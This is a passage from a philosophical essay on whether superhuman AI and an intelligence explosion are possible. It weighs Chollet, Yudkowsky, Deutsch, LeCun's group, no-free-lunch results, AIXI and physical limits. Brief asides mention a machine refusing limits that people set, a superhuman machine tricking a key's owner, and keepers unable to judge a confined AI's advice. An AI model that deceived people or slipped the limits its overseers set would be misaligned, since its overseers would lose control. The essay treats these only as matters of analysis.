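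The difficulty now is choosing the tasks. Suppose the examiners add a third, calming a frightened child, on which A and B score 4 and C scores 2. C no longer beats anyone on every task. Adding tasks can only remove this kind of superiority, so the longer the list, the less likely any machine is to count as superhuman. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", with superhuman ability in some domains, subhuman ability in others, and surprising mistakes even where it excels. If they are right, a machine might never meet Good's definition. It could still meet Bostrom's, if calming children is a permitted exception or not a "domain of interest".

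This may matter less than it seems, because an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities that go into designing better machines. A machine could have those abilities and still be hopeless with children, so a strange intelligence might start an explosion without being superhuman by Good's definition.

Kelly's second argument was that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, and that a device that does many jobs does none of them as well as a specialised tool. He noted that machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and precise cutting, yet no single machine outdoes an average person at everything physical. In the table, A and B each have eight points, divided differently. If every system had only eight points, none could beat A at both tasks, since that would take more than eight. But C has twelve points. Trade-offs prevent one system from beating another at everything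 only when the two have similar resources, and a machine's resources need not be similar to a person's. The engineering device that Drexler imagined in 1986 drew fifteen megawatts, whereas a human brain runs on about twenty watts.

Kelly's comparison with industrial machines is stronger as a forecast. A factory owner buys a crane and a lathe because one machine that did the work of both would be expensive and pointless. Buyers of AI may do the same. Superhuman intelligence would then be absent because nobody wanted to pay for it, which wouldn't make the idea meaningless.

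The table also leaves open whether C would be good at designing minds. If machine design is on the list of tasks, a machine that beats people at everything on the list beats them at design by definition. If the list contains only proving theorems and making diagnoses, we would have to assume that a machine skilled at these tasks is also skilled at design. In people, scores on different mental tests tend to rise together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that this is a fact about one species, and that a language model's high score on an IQ test doesn't have the same implications as a person's. Whether AI systems' scores also rise together has to be tested.

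### Bodies, cultures and environments

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the widely used neural network library Keras, raised a different objection in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quoted it at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to found.

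Chollet objected to the idea that intelligence is a brain in a jar, which engineers can improve without changing its surroundings. He doubted that a newborn human brain would learn to control an octopus's body, or survive for long on the sea floor. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence. A gifted person ten thousand years ago probably spoke a language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few problems that would have challenged a modern student. On this view, improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing the rest of the line, which doesn't raise output.

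Chollet then applied this to AI research. He argued that no individual can build an advanced AI system, because it takes a civilisation, with its books, computers and the work of a great many people over a long time. He concluded that a machine more intelligent than any one person would be no more able than a single human to build something greater than itself.

Good's argument has a gap. He compared his machine with "any man however clever", but to take over the design of machines it has to outdo the whole community that built it. If a thousand engineers built the machine and it is slightly better than the best of them, its owners have gained one more excellent engineer. Good might have answered that they could make copies of it, or that "far surpass" means much more than slightly better. Both answers are reasonable, but they require assumptions about cost and the size of the gain that his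 definition alone doesn't supply.

Yudkowsky agreed that every mind needs some experience of its environment, but saw no reason why it must need much. A machine might learn to use an octopus's body in three days instead of three decades. His main example was the board game Go. People built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, and he thought that no beginner working alone could reinvent it and beat a professional. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started without any human games and, after three days of playing against itself, was far better than any person.

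That refutes the general principle that no single system can overtake the accumulated work of a civilisation, but it is weaker evidence about AI research. Go has a short and complete set of rules, so a computer can simulate millions of games exactly, each with a definite winner. To find out whether a new AI design works, a machine may have to build it, train it and try it out, which could take months however well the machine thinks.

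Yudkowsky's other example was a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played against thousands of people who discussed their moves online, with four strong players to guide them. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky inferred that human brains combine inefficiently because speech connects them so slowly, so a machine might outdo a thousand people without having a thousand times as much processing power. This seems true of chess, where a crowd has to agree on one move at a time. Research is easier to divide, because a thousand chemists can run a thousand experiments without waiting for the group to agree on each one.

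He also asked why Chollet's reasoning would not show that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and even the cleverest of them never built a rocket. That question is a good test of any argument that rules out superhuman intelligence. Chollet could reply that people with brains much like ours lived for many thousands of years before anyone built a rocket, and that culture made the difference. History seems to support both views in part, because a better brain made an enormous difference possible, but that difference took a very long time to appear.

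Chollet also argued that if brains mattered most, the people with the highest IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and take over the world. But all human brains are roughly the same size and run at roughly the same speed. As Yudkowsky pointed out, Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. We can learn little from the small differences between people about a machine that differs from everybody by much more.

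The disagreement is clearest over Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined running AI researchers a thousand times faster while their access to computers stayed limited, and guessed that progress might then be fifty times as fast. This assumes that just under 2 per cent of research time is spent waiting for things that don't speed up, such as long computations. If the fraction is 20 per cent, research becomes only about five times as fast. Much of the dispute is about the size of this fraction, which general reflection on the nature of intelligence can't determine.

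### Is human understanding universal?

Some people accept that machines could think much faster than us but deny that they could think more deeply. Damien Sullivan, another of the 1998 commentators, suggested that all undamaged human beings and other sentient creatures "share the same area of comprehensibility". He was drawing on Turing's discovery that a fairly simple machine can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. An old personal computer is slower than a new one but can run the same programs in this sense, while a wristwatch cannot. Sullivan thought that people were already on the computer's side of this divide, and that only faith could support belief in a second divide above us.

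He put the argument more sharply in an email headed *Re: The Singularity* that July. Those who expect AI to match people assume a computer can carry out whatever a human mind does. But "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer", so he found it slightly incoherent to expect the computer to then become something people intrinsically could not understand.

The physicist David Deutsch developed a similar view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He called people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. They may run short of speed or memory, but computers can supply more of both. Deutsch thought any truth still out of our reach with that help would have to be inexplicable, and he compared believing in such truths to believing in the supernatural. He also thought universality need not arrive gradually, because a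 small change in the rules can give a system unlimited reach. For example, Roman numerals eventually need new symbols for larger numbers, but a system with place values can express any number.

This is a serious reply to Vinge, who tried to explain strong superhumanity by asking whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight if it ran fast enough. Sullivan and Deutsch can agree that it wouldn't, because dogs lack whatever makes human understanding universal. But this is evidence of a threshold between dogs and people, and doesn't show that there is another between people and something higher. Hanson argued similarly in 1998 that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can form abstract theories even of minds very unlike their own.

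The argument is weaker when we account for time and memory. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out a computer's program. But at one step a second, the person would need about 32 years to reproduce what a machine running a billion steps a second does in one second. The person might still not understand the program at the end. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible answers without knowing any Chinese. Searle used the story to argue that running a program isn't enough for a computer to understand anything. The story works at least as well against the idea that a person can understand a mind just by emulating it.

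Memory poses a subtler problem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check more than a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand why the method works and can check any particular case, but nobody holds the whole proof in mind as they might hold a short one. This may be a limit on human understanding, though Deutsch could say that the explanation is the method, which people do understand. But suppose that a good design for an economy or a living cell depended on ten thousand simple facts that interact in ways no summary captures. A mind that could consider all of them together might notice things that people would miss, even if people could understand each step.

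Replying to his commentators in 1998, Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view and had come to find it increasingly plausible. He described a creature much like a person but with extraordinarily good "intuition". Its decision-making part might be no deeper than a human being, while the processes that supplied it with ideas coordinated vast amounts of information. In practice, such a creature would be very like strong superhumanity. Vinge also agreed with Sullivan that superhuman minds probably wouldn't discover why anything exists or compute effectively with infinite numbers.

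Universality also depends on having time to learn. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky described showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody from 1517. They would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature is related to its pressure. Deutsch would say that a patient teacher could explain it to them, and this is surely correct. But the keepers in Vinge's story of the locked house have to decide whether to follow the prisoner's advice before they have learned enough to understand it. Being able to understand it after years of study is little help to them, and by then the prisoner will have thought of a great deal more.

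Partial understanding of superhuman minds may still be useful. In a September 1998 email discussion with colleagues, Hal Finney considered the common comparison between people facing such minds and insects facing people. Insects know nothing of human society, but butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches thrive around us. Each has a crude model of the world that predicts the few human actions relevant to it. Finney thought people might likewise predict some of what superhuman minds would do without coming close to understanding their thoughts. The example is less comforting than it sounds, because cockroaches don't foresee that people will poison them.

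### People as specialists

The idea of a universal computer reappeared in an argument that began in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, had denied that human intelligence is general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun and three co-authors responded two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). On their account, universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate, a notion from mathematical theories of intelligence. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, means being able to learn any computable task, given enough time, memory and data. He held that human brains are general in this sense.

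Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people are neither universal nor general. Even if a brain is roughly equivalent to a universal computer, which they thought far from obvious, people have finite time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel general, they said, because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Kelly had made much the same reply to arguments from universal computation. He wrote that two systems that are equivalent when time doesn't matter may be very unequal when it does. A critic of superhuman intelligence who accepts this reply can't also argue that, since people already understand everything in principle, machines could never be deeper than people in any way that matters. That argument also depends on ignoring time and memory.

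In the 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is not good at chess compared with the best computers. He only seems good because other people are worse. Evolution equipped us to walk, see and grasp, and we barely notice how hard these things are, whereas a fairly simple program can outplay us at chess.

But this shows only that people are not the best possible chess players. Whether their intelligence is general depends on the range of things they can learn. Evolution did not prepare people for chess, yet they can learn it, along with algebra, surgery and flying an aeroplane. The authors accept that people can quickly learn a wide range of things, so much of the disagreement is about how wide the range must be to count as "general".

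They also rely, as Chollet did, on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result which implies that no problem-solving method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. For example, if all possible sequences of coin tosses are equally likely, a thousand heads followed by another head is exactly as likely as a thousand heads followed by a tail, so we learn nothing about the next toss from the first thousand. A method that predicts some sequences better than another method must therefore predict other sequences worse.

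Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet explains that the theorem has little effect on the argument because not all sequences are equally likely in our world. Patterns tend to continue, and some methods exploit a wider range of them than others. He compared three ways of predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased.

One method always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is perfect for one particular coin and learns nothing about any other.

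Another is a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous. After seeing *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next head a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). If 73 of the first 100 tosses are heads, its prediction is about 0.725, almost as good as the specialist's. If only seven are heads, its prediction drops to about 0.08, while the specialist still predicts 0.73.

The third method is to ask a person. If the tosses keep repeating head, tail, tail, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of about one third for heads and never improves on it. A person notices the pattern and soon predicts each toss almost perfectly.

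Each of these methods handles a wider range of coins than the one before it, but none is universal. Generality can therefore come in degrees without covering every conceivable problem. The wider method does have a small disadvantage, since Laplace's rule starts at one half and takes time to catch up with the specialist on the specialist's own coin. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that specialisation has advantages, but they compare specialised machines with general machines, whereas Good compared machines with people. A system that folds both proteins and laundry will probably lose to a specialist at each task, as they say, but it could still beat every person at both.

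The authors want to replace the goal of general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that are beyond people. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. Designing AI systems is a task people can do, so a system that met this definition could learn to do it better than they can. Although the authors reject the word "general", such a system would therefore satisfy the part of Good's definition on which his argument depends.

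Their measure also depends on which tasks are chosen. If one system learns languages faster and another learns laboratory work faster, neither is the faster learner overall. They acknowledge that they haven't defined which tasks are useful, and leave that question to others. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" also leaves the choice of tasks undefined.

They do allow that one system might contain many specialists and send each request to the part that suits it. Some large models already work in roughly this way. Whether to call such a system one general machine or a collection of specialists is partly a matter of convention, as with Drexler's AI services. The choice of label makes little difference to what the system can do, although Drexler would add that how the parts are connected and who directs them matter a great deal.

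### Intelligence about means and about ends

Pinker suggested that intelligence, if we must define it, is something like the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. This definition leaves out the choice of goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021) that this omission is a problem for a well-known argument that AI is dangerous. The argument's first claim is that machines may become superintelligent. Its second, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine might have a worthless or terrible goal.

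Müller and Cannon thought that the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to a given end, and it could serve any goal. General intelligence, as people have it, includes the ability to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. An engineer building a weapon, for example, may stop and wonder whether she should. If superintelligence means more of this general ability, a superintelligent machine might also question a terrible goal. If it means only instrumental skill, the machine may fall short of the general superiority the word suggests.

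The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, Orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon Instrumental vs General Intelligence Distinction* (2021) that a machine could be able to reflect on its goals without being disposed to change them. Suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might follow every argument in moral philosophy and explain brilliantly why paperclips don't matter. But when it considers whether to adopt a better goal, it judges the change by its present goal, which it keeps because it sees that changing it would lead to fewer paperclips.

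Häggström's reply succeeds if it is possible to understand a moral reason without caring about it. Some philosophers deny this, holding that anyone who truly sees that an action is wrong will have at least some motive not to do it. They would still have to explain why this should be true of machines as well as human beings. The dispute matters little to whether superhuman intelligence is possible, because people could give a machine the goal of finding a better machine design, and instrumental intelligence would be enough to pursue it. It matters more to what happens afterwards. A machine that truly questioned its goals might refuse a harmful order, but it might also refuse to stay within limits that people had set for good reasons.

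### Which objections would stop an intelligence explosion?

Chollet's claim that intelligence depends on its surroundings is the only one of the four that, if true, could rule out an intelligence explosion. If progress in AI depends mainly on experiments, equipment and the combined work of many people, and better machines do little to speed these up, each generation of machines will help only modestly in building the next. But this would be a fact about research, and nobody can establish it by analysing the concept of intelligence. Someone could accept everything Chollet wrote about octopuses and feral children and still think that a machine with enough computers and access to human knowledge has all the surroundings it needs.

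If intelligence is many abilities, people will have to describe an intelligence explosion differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially if there is no scale of intelligence. But somebody could record how long each generation of machines takes to design the next. If the first took 24 months, the second 12, the third 6, and so on, the total would never reach 48 months, however many generations followed. That would be an explosion by any ordinary standard, and nobody would need to measure intelligence to recognize it. Kelly expected something less like a nuclear explosion than like the Cambrian explosion, the period about 540 million years ago when many new kinds of animal appeared. A great variety of new minds could also appear very quickly.

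Even if humans can understand anything that any mind can, that would not prevent an intelligence explosion either. It would rule out minds that are in principle beyond our understanding, but not minds that think a million times faster than ours, and that speed is enough to accelerate any design work that consists mostly of thinking. People might always be several generations behind, but they could hope to understand the results eventually, so Vinge would be wrong to treat the future as strictly unknowable.

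If people are specialists, an intelligence explosion is no less likely and may even be easier to imagine. If specialised systems outperform general ones, the first machine to surpass people at AI research may be one that does little else. It would not be superhuman in Good's sense or in Bostrom's, and it might be unable to discuss anything but computers sensibly, but it could still design successors with wider abilities. The argument for an explosion can therefore rest on the premise that machines could become better than human research teams at designing the next machines. This is a much weaker premise than Good's, which was that a machine could rank above every person in intellectual ability as a whole. It leaves open the more practical questions of whether people can build such machines and how long the improvements would continue.

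## Limits set by mathematics and physics

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion would fail if a law of mathematics or physics stopped machines at or just above human ability, however well people designed them. Several results look like such limits. Most of them do restrict what any mind can do, including human minds, so they matter to the argument only if people are already close to them.

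### No free lunch

Both Chollet and Goldfeder's group used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against the idea of general intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997, which covers methods that search for a good option among many. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains that Wolpert and Macready averaged each method's performance over every possible function from one finite set to another, counting each function equally.

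Suppose that three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a searcher opens them one at a time, looking for a 1. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. A searcher who works from left to right finds a 1 on the first try in four of the eight cases, on the second in two, and on the third in one. The remaining case has no 1 to find. Working from right to left gives the same results, and so does opening the middle box first and using its contents to decide where to look next. When all eight cases are equally likely, an open box reveals nothing about the closed ones, so intelligence doesn't help the searcher choose which to open next.

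Now suppose that the numbers never decrease from left to right, which leaves only 000, 001, 011 and 111. A search for a 1 succeeds on the first try in three of these four cases if it starts from the right, but in only one if it starts from the left. Even this slight regularity makes one search method better than another.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all search methods do equally well on a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling the values among the positions in any of its problems always gives a problem that is also in the set. The four fillings above fail this test because shuffling 001 can give 100, which is not among them. Few sets pass. With three boxes, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of fillings are closed under permutation, and with four boxes,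 only 31 of 65,535 are. Igel and Toussaint add that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set. For example, shuffling all the heights on a map would turn the hills and valleys into noise.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that nearly all possible datasets have no pattern to learn. At most about one in half a million strings of 0s and 1s has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Real data are much more compressible, and data from different fields seem to share some of their structure. To test this, the team rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, as images and gave them to neural networks designed for pictures. The networks learned the tables well enough for the team to prove limits on their errors, apparently because such networks favour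 simple patterns of any kind.

So Yudkowsky was right in his reply to Chollet, and the theorem sets no upper limit on intelligence in a world that has patterns. If it did, people would on average be no better at solving problems than earthworms. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues similarly that the theorem's assumption would make all general learning futile, which contradicts our experience. A weaker result holds in our world, that for every learner there is some task at which it fails and another learner succeeds. So no machine can be the best at every task, but it doesn't have to be to design machines better than people do.

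### A formula for intelligence

If it is a mistake to count all problems equally, we could give simple problems more weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that a bias of this kind restores the free lunch. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already used the same idea to define intelligence, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from an informal definition much like Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, and turned it into a formula:

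Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. After each action it returns an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
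- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

An environment with a 10-bit description thus counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is only one environment. A crude program that records which actions have earned reward, and usually repeats them, scores higher because it gets some reward in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter thought people might not score especially well either, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

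A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights each one as in the formula, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in every case. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose shortest description is over a billion bits long. That short program would itself be a description of the string, which is a contradiction.

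This ceiling excludes very little. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that although no program reaches the maximum, some come as close to it as anyone likes. In the paper's version of the measure, later rewards count for less, so nearly all the score depends on a limited number of early actions. A large enough table could list what AIXI would do in every situation through those early actions. The proof shows only that such a table exists. Nobody has a general method for filling it in, and it might need more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

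Leike and Hutter also found a more serious problem, that the ranking of agents depends on the reference machine. One machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines changes K by no more than the translator's length. That hardly matters when we measure complexity, but a few bits of K make a large difference to an environment's weight.

For example, for any agent, there is an environment that gives no reward forever after the first action that agent takes, and full reward forever after any other first action. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has such a short program that it carries 99.9 per cent of the total weight. The agent then scores at most 0.001, even if it is AIXI built for a different reference machine, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With other contrived machines, Leike and Hutter could raise the score of any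 program, including one that does nothing, close to the maximum.

A natural choice of reference machine might exclude such tricks, but nobody has found a principled way to identify one. Requiring that the machines translate easily into each other wouldn't exclude the rigged machine, which needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. Averaging over all the machines doesn't remove the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that such averages give the same class of weightings as single machines do, so someone still has to decide how much each machine counts.

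Systems that only make predictions are less vulnerable to a bad initial assumption. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), changing the reference machine alters the constants in a bound on the predictor's errors, but not its form. A predictor can correct itself because it sees the right answer after each guess. An agent doesn't learn what reward an untried action would have brought, so a bad initial assumption may last for ever.

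Comparing minds task by task, as with the three systems that proved theorems and diagnosed illnesses, requires no weights, but Leike and Hutter showed that it fails if the list of tasks includes every environment a computer could simulate. For any agent, we can devise an environment that rewards its choices and punishes any others, so no agent can match all the others in every environment and beat them in some. A machine can be superhuman only relative to a shorter list, such as the tasks that matter to people. AIXI might not come first on such a list. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, and that an agent that starts with knowledge of the Earth can do better here.

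One proof that superhuman AI is impossible also depends heavily on a definition. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, required that such a system never lose to a human at any game and never play worse than an average person. He let the human opponent read the system's program but assumed that the system could not predict the human. In his example, two players take turns either to stop the game and take the larger share of a pot, or to let the pot grow. A machine that stops at once does worse than ordinary people, who usually let the pot grow for a while. If the machine waits, the human, who knows its strategy, can exploit it. But anyone who can read an opponent's plans has this advantage, whatever the opponent's ability. Ismail accepted that the machine might be superhuman if the human could not read its program.

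### Hard problems

Vinge and Drexler both imagined minds that run a million times faster than ours. How much that speed helps depends on the problem. If a machine has to try every possibility, each extra bit doubles the work, so a million-fold speed-up (about 2²⁰) lets it handle only about 20 more bits in the same time. Suppose a computer can try every 60-bit key to a cipher in a day. A computer a million times faster could try every 80-bit key in a day, but trying every 128-bit key would still take it about 770 billion years.

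In the 1998 discussion, the physicist Michael Nielsen used facts of this kind to answer Vinge's claim that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable. He argued that even a machine that dominated every area of life people care about would be subject to complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. His example was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which gives a short description of a logic circuit that may be exponentially larger and asks for the circuit's output. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary method can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen wrote that the same was true of quantum computers, which is widely believed but unproven.

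He also expected people to find more limits within the physics they already had. In 1982, for example, physicists used elementary facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

The usual reply is that these theorems are about the worst case, and the cases people want to solve may be much easier. Drexler wrote in 1986 that a long natural protein could fold in an astronomical number of plausible ways, and that the best programs could not predict which one it would take. Even in simplified models of folding, nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best fold. Yet in 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Natural proteins are a special group whose folding is comparatively predictable, because they have to fold reliably for cells to work. AlphaFold could learn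 their regularities from the many structures that biologists had already measured, without searching through all the folds.

Such shortcuts fail when somebody has deliberately removed the regularities, as designers of good ciphers try to do. A superhuman machine trying to get a 128-bit key would do better to trick the key's owner than to search for it. Nielsen was therefore right that complexity theory bounds such a machine, but the bound is far above human level, because people are much worse than computers at exhaustive search. The bound would matter more if finding better AI designs were like breaking a cipher, because then even very fast machines would improve slowly. If it is more like predicting protein shapes, they might find shortcuts. Complexity theory alone doesn't settle which comparison is better.

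### Forecasts and missing evidence

Speed and precision also help little in predicting chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. A system's *Lyapunov time* is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. If the initial error is *d* and the Lyapunov time is *T*, the error after time *t* is roughly *d* × *e*^(*t*/*T*). Measuring the starting point a million times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by *T* × ln(1,000,000), or about 14 Lyapunov times.

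The gain in prediction time depends on the system. The Lyapunov time of the inner solar system is about five million years, so astronomers would gain about 70 million years. For a jointed pendulum with a Lyapunov time of one second, the gain would be 14 seconds. Weather forecasters would gain less than the formula implies, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems.

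Chaos is a good reason to doubt that a machine could work out years in advance how the whole world would respond to its plan. It is less of an obstacle to a machine that can keep watching and adjusting, as a cyclist does to stay upright without predicting every wobble.

Other questions are hard because the evidence is missing. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) discuss what econometricians call identification problems, which do not shrink as a sample grows. One of their examples is the US household survey of employment, which had a response rate of 67.1 per cent in July 2025. If 60 per cent of the people who respond to such a survey have a certain characteristic, they make up about 40 per cent of everyone approached. Another 33 per cent did not answer, so the true figure could be anywhere from 40 to 73 per cent.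 Approaching ten times as many people would leave the range just as wide if the response rate stayed the same. To narrow it, statisticians need a different kind of data, such as tax records, or an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

Medicine has the same difficulty, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have fared on another. Randomised trials help, but some patients drop out or don't take their assigned drug.

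In these problems, the best possible performance may be near the human level. A competent statistician can already calculate the range from 40 to 73 per cent, and a more intelligent being can't narrow it by thinking harder. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the dominant kind of AI will outperform people here. This limit applies to what a machine can infer from a given body of evidence, so a superhuman one might still think of a new source of data or a cheap experiment that nobody had tried. Dominitz and Manski also reject the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula, because they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones.

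### Energy and matter

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, identifies two limits on any machine, however intelligent. It can't break the laws of physics, and it can't compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, couldn't compute with unlimited time. Fox argues that the two limits are probably one, because as far as anyone knows an ordinary computer could eventually simulate any physical process. Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster, but they can't solve any that an ordinary computer couldn't eventually solve. If Fox is right, human brains are under the same limit. He disagrees with Alfonseca's group about how far such limits on computation rule out proofs of containment.

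Physics also limits the energy efficiency of computation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but a common one is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Landauer's bound would let a machine running on the brain's 20 watts erase about seven million times that many bits a second. The possible gain in efficiency could be much smaller, because multiplying two numbers on an ordinary chip may erase thousands of bits, and nobody knows how much arithmetic corresponds to one signal between neurons. If each operation erased 10,000 bits, the factor would fall to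 700. Landauer's bound applies only to erasure, though, so a computer that avoided erasing information could in principle use even less energy. The calculation is too rough to show how much better than a brain a machine could be, but it gives no reason to think that energy would stop machines at the human level, especially since they can use more than 20 watts.

The speed of light is a more awkward constraint for very fast minds. Light needs about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, this would seem like more than 18 hours. Such a mind could fit comfortably in a building, but the distant parts of one spread around the planet would be more like a group of people exchanging letters.

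Drexler argued that improvement must end somewhere. According to quantum mechanics, a limited amount of matter can be arranged in only a finite number of ways, though that number is "more than just astronomically large". For any clear goal, one of these arrangements must be the best or tied for best, so progress towards that goal must eventually stop. He thought it would stop permanently in one field after another.

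The argument seems correct, and it means that Good's machines could not go on improving for ever with fixed resources, but we can't tell from it where they would have to stop. Drexler compared some limits to a line somewhere between a few paces away and the horizon, and noted that the best possible computer depends on what we want to compute and what we are willing to spend.

The human brain is very unlikely to be close to the best possible arrangement for thinking. Evolution had to make brains out of living cells, power them with food, and keep them small enough for a baby's head to pass through its mother's pelvis. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second at most, roughly three million times slower than light. None of these restrictions applies to a computer. This comparison suggests that physics allows intelligence beyond the human level, but it doesn't show how to achieve it,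 because better hardware does not guarantee better thinking.

### Power, chips and data in 2026

In practice, AI developers face much tighter limits. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, spends about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules on each 16-bit operation at full speed. That is about 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, or 25,000 times the minimum if an operation erases 10,000 bits. Engineers therefore have plenty of room to make chips more efficient, but until they do, more computation will require more power stations. In its September 2026 ranking of AI data centres, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, put the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the power used by 47 million human brains.

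Money for chips and buildings is another limit. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would exceed the present output of the world economy in about nine years. The growth in spending must therefore slow long before then, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Developers also face a shortage of training text. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can generate more examples in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but this is harder in subjects that need human judgement.

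Any of these shortages could delay superhuman intelligence, perhaps for a long time, and a shortage of computers could also slow an intelligence explosion that had already begun. But these shortages depend on present methods. A child learns to speak from perhaps 100 million words, with a brain that uses less power than most incandescent light bulbs. The brain thus learns with far less data and energy than today's AI, and no known law of physics prevents engineers from building a system that does the same.

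### Are people out of reach?

Some critics make a much stronger claim, that computers cannot even equal human beings. The physicist Roger Penrose argued for this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), using a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. In outline, the argument goes:

1. Suppose that everything a human mathematician can establish follows from some set of rules, F, that a computer could apply.
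2. The mathematician can see that F is sound, meaning that it never leads to a false conclusion.
3. By Gödel's theorem, if F is consistent, there is a statement about numbers, G, that is true but that nobody can prove within F.
4. The mathematician can therefore see that G is true, although G does not follow from F. This contradicts the first step.

Penrose concluded that human understanding is not computation, and that it must depend on some undiscovered physics in the brain.

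Most critics reject the second step. The rules that describe a real mathematician would be so complicated that nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they were sound, and they might not be, since mathematicians make mistakes. Without the second step, the mathematician knows only that *if* F is consistent then G is true, and a computer can prove that as well.

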